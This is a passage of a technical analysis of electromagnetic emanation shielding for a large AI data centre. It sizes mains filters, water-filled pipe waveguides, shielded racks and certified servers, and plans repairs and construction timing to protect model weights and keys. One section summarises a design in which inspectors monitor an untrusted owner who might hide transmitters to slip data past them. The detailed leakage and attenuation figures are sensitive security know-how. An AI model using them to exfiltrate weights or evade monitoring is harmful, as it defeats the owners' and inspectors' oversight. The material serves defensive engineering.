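Here P is the power and V is the voltage between phases. At 100 MW and 415 V, the current is about 139,000 A per phase, assuming an ideal load. With filters rated at 400 A, the site would need 348 per phase, or 1,044 in all. If the neutral wires carried as much current and needed the same filters, the total would be nearly 1,400. Power Systems Design shows a TEMPEST filter for data centres rated at 16 A, and the site would need about 8,700 of those per phase.

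Filtering at a higher voltage reduces the current and the number of filters.

| Voltage | Current per phase | 400 A filters per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 415 V | 139,000 A | 348 |
| 13.8 kV | 4,200 A | 11 |
| 33 kV | 1,750 A | 5 |

Filters are harder to build for a higher supply voltage. A filter usually has capacitors between the wire and ground, which draw a current proportional to the voltage. A 10 microfarad capacitor draws about 0.9 A from a 415 V supply at 60 Hz, but 72 A from a 33 kV supply. The designer would have to use smaller capacitors and larger coils, with insulation for the higher voltage.

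Filtering at 33 kV also requires putting the transformers inside the shield, because everything between the filters and the racks can carry red signals. The hall would need at least 40 transformers rated at 2.5 megavolt-amperes each, along with space, cooling and fire protection for them. If the owner put the filters at a distant substation and left the cables from there to the hall outside the shield, the cables could pick up signals from the hall and radiate them.

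One reading of the 1995 American installation manual would exempt the site from mains filters, because its load is a thousand times the 100 kVA threshold. But if the exemption depends on machines masking each other's signals, it doesn't suit a training cluster, whose processors work in step.

Filters wouldn't hide that slow rhythm either, and they may also let through faster signals. MIRI explains that a filter must pass frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency to avoid large power losses. Commercial TEMPEST filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range, so a buyer who wants the NSA's 100 dB of attenuation at 1 kHz should check the data sheet.

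Energy storage would be a better remedy for slow changes. If the load fell from 100 MW to 70 MW for half of each second, batteries or capacitors would have to absorb and deliver 15 MW to hold the supply steady at 85 MW, but they would need to store only about 2 kWh. Even then, an observer could see when a run started or stopped, unless the owner kept the average load constant by running other work.

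### Cooling water

The racks turn nearly all their power into heat. If cooling water warms by 10 °C in the hall, removing 100 MW takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow would need about 150 pipes with a 10 cm bore, plus as many for the return.

By the vent formula, an empty 10 cm pipe blocks only frequencies below about 1.8 GHz. Filling it with water lowers this cutoff to about 0.2 GHz, because radio waves are shorter in water and fit more easily into the pipe. But water also absorbs some of the signal, with a loss in pure water at 25 °C of about 39 dB per metre at 1 GHz. This loss rises roughly with the square of the frequency, so at 10 GHz a few centimetres of water are enough to reduce the signal by 100 dB.

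A water-filled metal pipe attenuates signals least just above its cutoff frequency, where the pipe no longer blocks the signal and the water absorbs little of it. For a 10 cm pipe, this is at about 240 MHz, where the combined loss is only 4 dB per metre. The table gives the length of pipe that would provide at least 100 dB of attenuation at every frequency above the cutoff.

| Bore | Cutoff when empty | Cutoff when full | Length for 100 dB when full |
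|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.8 GHz | 0.2 GHz | 25 m |
| 2 cm | 8.8 GHz | 1.0 GHz | 1 m |
| 1 cm | 17.6 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 25 cm |

A builder could therefore weld a bundle of 1 cm tubes into the pipe where it crosses the shield. Water absorbs about 40% less at 45 °C, so half a metre would be a safer length than 25 cm. The 1 cm tubes would also block signals up to 10 GHz when the pipe was drained for maintenance, whereas tubes with a 2 cm bore could leak some of them. Narrow tubes may clog, so the owner needs a way to clean them without breaking the shield.

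The usual plastic section in a coolant pipe weakens electrical signals but doesn't stop them, because the coolant also conducts electricity. At the conductivity MIRI assumes for treated coolant, the water in a 15 cm plastic section of a 10 cm pipe has a resistance of about 19,000 ohms. MIRI proposes electrically connecting both the pipe and the water to the enclosure wall, or breaking the conducting path by letting the water fall through air into a clear plastic tank.

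### Shielded racks

The owner could instead shield each rack. This would protect against a receiver inside the hall, which neither the land nor the outer shell can do. An antenna 3 m from a rack receives 40 dB more than one at 300 m, so the worst permitted server would need about 91 dB of shielding instead of 51. Noise from neighbouring racks would reduce the shielding needed by an uncertain amount. The SL5 draft's requirement for racks that meet the 94-106 specification makes more sense against a receiver inside the hall than against one at the fence, since the draft covers attackers who may use insiders and tampered hardware.

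Current products provide less attenuation than 94-106 requires. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) offers up to 80 dB, with built-in power filters and panels for optical fibre. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* provide at least 60 dB. Combined with 300 m of land, even 60 dB would exceed the attenuation needed for the worst permitted server by 9 dB, though that margin is thin given how quickly shielded doors wear.

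An AI rack would be harder to fit into such a cabinet. Each 125 kW rack would draw about 174 A per phase and need its own filters, so the site would still need at least 2,400 filters. MIRI warns that the airflow, power cables and many optical links of AI racks all make 94-106 difficult to meet.

The airflow is manageable only if water removes most of the heat. If 15% of a rack's heat goes into air that warms by 15 °C, the rack needs about 1 cubic metre of air a second. NAVFAC specifies the pressure drop of honeycomb vents at an air speed of 3 metres a second. At that speed, the rack needs 0.35 square metres of honeycomb for the incoming air and the same area for the outgoing air. Cooling the whole rack with air would take about 2.3 square metres each way, more than the area of a typical rack door.

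Most of the site's 800 racks might need shielding, because Weight Enclaves include the machines for training and inference. An inspector could test a random sample of the rack doors. If 5% of the doors leaked, a sample of 60 would include at least one leaking door about 95% of the time. After finding one, the inspector would have to test the remaining doors to find every leak.

### Certified equipment and constant repairs

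A fourth option is to buy servers that pass an emission test themselves. Even the 25% premium that the US Air Force estimated in the 1980s would add $800 million to the cost of the site's racks, compared with $18 million for a steel shell. The premium for AI servers could be quite different, but it would have to be below 1% to match the cost of the shell.

Repairs would be a bigger problem. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures in large AI data centres happen daily, and sometimes hourly, which works out to between 365 and 8,760 a year. They don't give a rate for each type of part, and technicians can fix some faults without replacing anything, so the calculations below show the most work these failures could cause.

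Under the German rules, even a like-for-like replacement requires a new short measurement. The public rules don't say how long this takes, but if it took four hours and one part failed every hour, an average of four measurements would be under way at any time. If BSI treated each rack as one set, four racks (288 processors in total) would be out of use, or 0.5% of the site. An operator might accept that, but moving a water-cooled rack to a test room could take much longer than four hours.

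Spare parts would be harder to manage. A revised processor board from outside the approved inventory would require a full new approval. To avoid this, the owner could buy all its spares at the outset. Over five years, it would need about 1,800 parts at one failure a day, or 44,000 at one an hour. If every failed part were a processor, 44,000 would be three-quarters of the number originally installed.

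Shielding the hall avoids these approvals because the shield doesn't depend on which processor is inside, but frequent repair visits would wear out its doors. If staff made one repair an hour, opening the door once to enter and once to leave, a single door would reach NAVFAC's figure of 10,000 openings in about seven months. The owner would need several doors and would have to replace their contact fingers regularly. The SL5 draft also requires entrances with two interlocking doors, so at least one could stay closed while people passed through. If both were radio-shielded, the entrance could keep much of its protection.

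Shielded racks spread the wear over 800 doors, which would each open about 11 times a year for repairs. But opening a door exposes the whole rack, so the operator should first stop work on protected models in that rack.

The table compares the four designs at this site.

| Design | Receiver at the fence | Receiver in the hall | Power lines and pipes | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Probably adequate for most processor signals | No protection | Little protection | No new test |
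| Shielded hall | Strong protection | No protection | Filters and pipe fittings at the shell | Check the hall doors regularly |
| Shielded racks | Strong protection | 60 to 80 dB with current products | Filters and pipe fittings at every rack | Check the rack door |
| Certified equipment | Depends on the level | Not guaranteed | Strict limits only at Level A or I | New measurement, or new approval |

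Certified equipment is a poor fit for the processors, but it could suit small numbers of devices that change rarely, such as the encryption devices on links between buildings. Certifying those devices would not protect every key, because under the SL5 draft each processor in a Weight Enclave also stores its own keys. The hall or the racks therefore still need some protection. For this example, a moderately shielded hall with land around it looks like the best starting point. The owner could add shielded racks if it considered a receiver inside the hall a serious threat.

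### Retrofitting an untrusted data centre

MIRI considers the opposite case, in which the data centre's owner is the adversary. It imagines an international agreement that limits what countries may do with AI chips, with inspectors monitoring the data links of a site they don't trust. The owner may hide transmitters in the servers to get data past the monitors. The defences have to work in existing buildings, which MIRI believes is possible.

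The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Cables, pipes and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. A transmitter inside the enclosure jams radio signals, while a separate antenna monitors for hidden signals. Because the inspectors know the jamming waveform, they can subtract it from what their antenna receives. In earlier work with ordinary radios, this kind of subtraction reduced the jamming by 39 dB. Filters protect the power lines, and inspectors add noise at the low frequencies that the filters let through.

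The enclosure doesn't have to provide 100 dB of shielding because noise also helps hide the signal. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, limiting a channel 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits a second requires a signal about 62 dB weaker than the noise. The enclosure provides part of that difference by weakening the signal, and stronger noise can provide the rest.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or $3.5 million to $15 million for the 100 groups at the example site. Filters probably account for most of the cost, and their price is uncertain because manufacturers largely make them by hand to order. The estimate also assumes production for AI clusters worldwide. The study took three weeks, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and having skilled attackers test it before anyone relies on the design.

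An owner who wants to keep secrets shouldn't adopt MIRI's target unchanged. MIRI tolerates a few thousand bits a second because that is too slow for most of the cheating it wants to prevent. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take about three and a half years, but copying a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. An enclosure that meets the target might protect keys well, since accidental emissions are likely to carry much less information than a hidden transmitter, but meeting the target doesn't guarantee that.

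### What to settle before construction

Thiergart and colleagues argue that owners can't add SL5 protection at short notice, and IAPS finds that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes necessary. This may be too sweeping for emanations, since MIRI's design uses metal enclosures and jammers that can go around existing racks. Nevo also wants a government study of SL5 facilities to consider converting existing sites. A measure can wait if workers can install it later without closing the hall.

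The IIT Research Institute estimates that adding a steel shell to an existing building costs 50 to 100% more than including it in a new one. For the example site, that is an extra $9 million to $18 million, which the owner could easily afford. Closing the site during the work would cost more. If the $3.2 billion of racks last five years, they lose about $1.75 million in value each day, so a month without them would cost nearly three times as much as including the shell from the start. A shell added later may also shield less well.

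| Measure | When to decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land and boundary | Before buying the site | Neighbours may later occupy the missing land |
| Shielding under the floor | Before construction | Nobody can reach it beneath 800 loaded racks |
| Filter voltage and location | Before construction | It determines where the transformers go |
| Pipe entries | Before construction | Changing them later stops the cooling |
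| Grounding | Before construction | It runs beneath and between the racks |
| Optical fibre without metal | Before pulling cables | A later replacement interrupts the network |
| Energy storage | Can wait if the owner reserves space | It can connect to the existing supply |
| Shielded racks | Can wait if the owner reserves space, airflow and floor strength | Workers can install them group by group |
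| Certified encryption devices | Can wait | There are few of them |

An owner who isn't sure about the shell could at least install the floor shielding, leave joints for the walls and gather the pipes and cables at a few entry points. This would preserve most of the option to complete the shell later, at a fraction of the price.

Expected supply delays are another reason to order early. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a January 2025 memorandum from the US Director of National Intelligence requires all SCIFs in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects delays for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers, and higher costs for materials and labour. AI companies aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029 would be buying many of the same parts at the same time.

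The builders should also finish the shield's acceptance tests before the racks arrive. Testers need access to both sides of the walls and to every seam, and a welder can repair the shield in an empty hall without endangering $3.2 billion of equipment. The owner can then repeat the measurements with the racks installed but switched off, to find any leaks that the pipes and cables have introduced.
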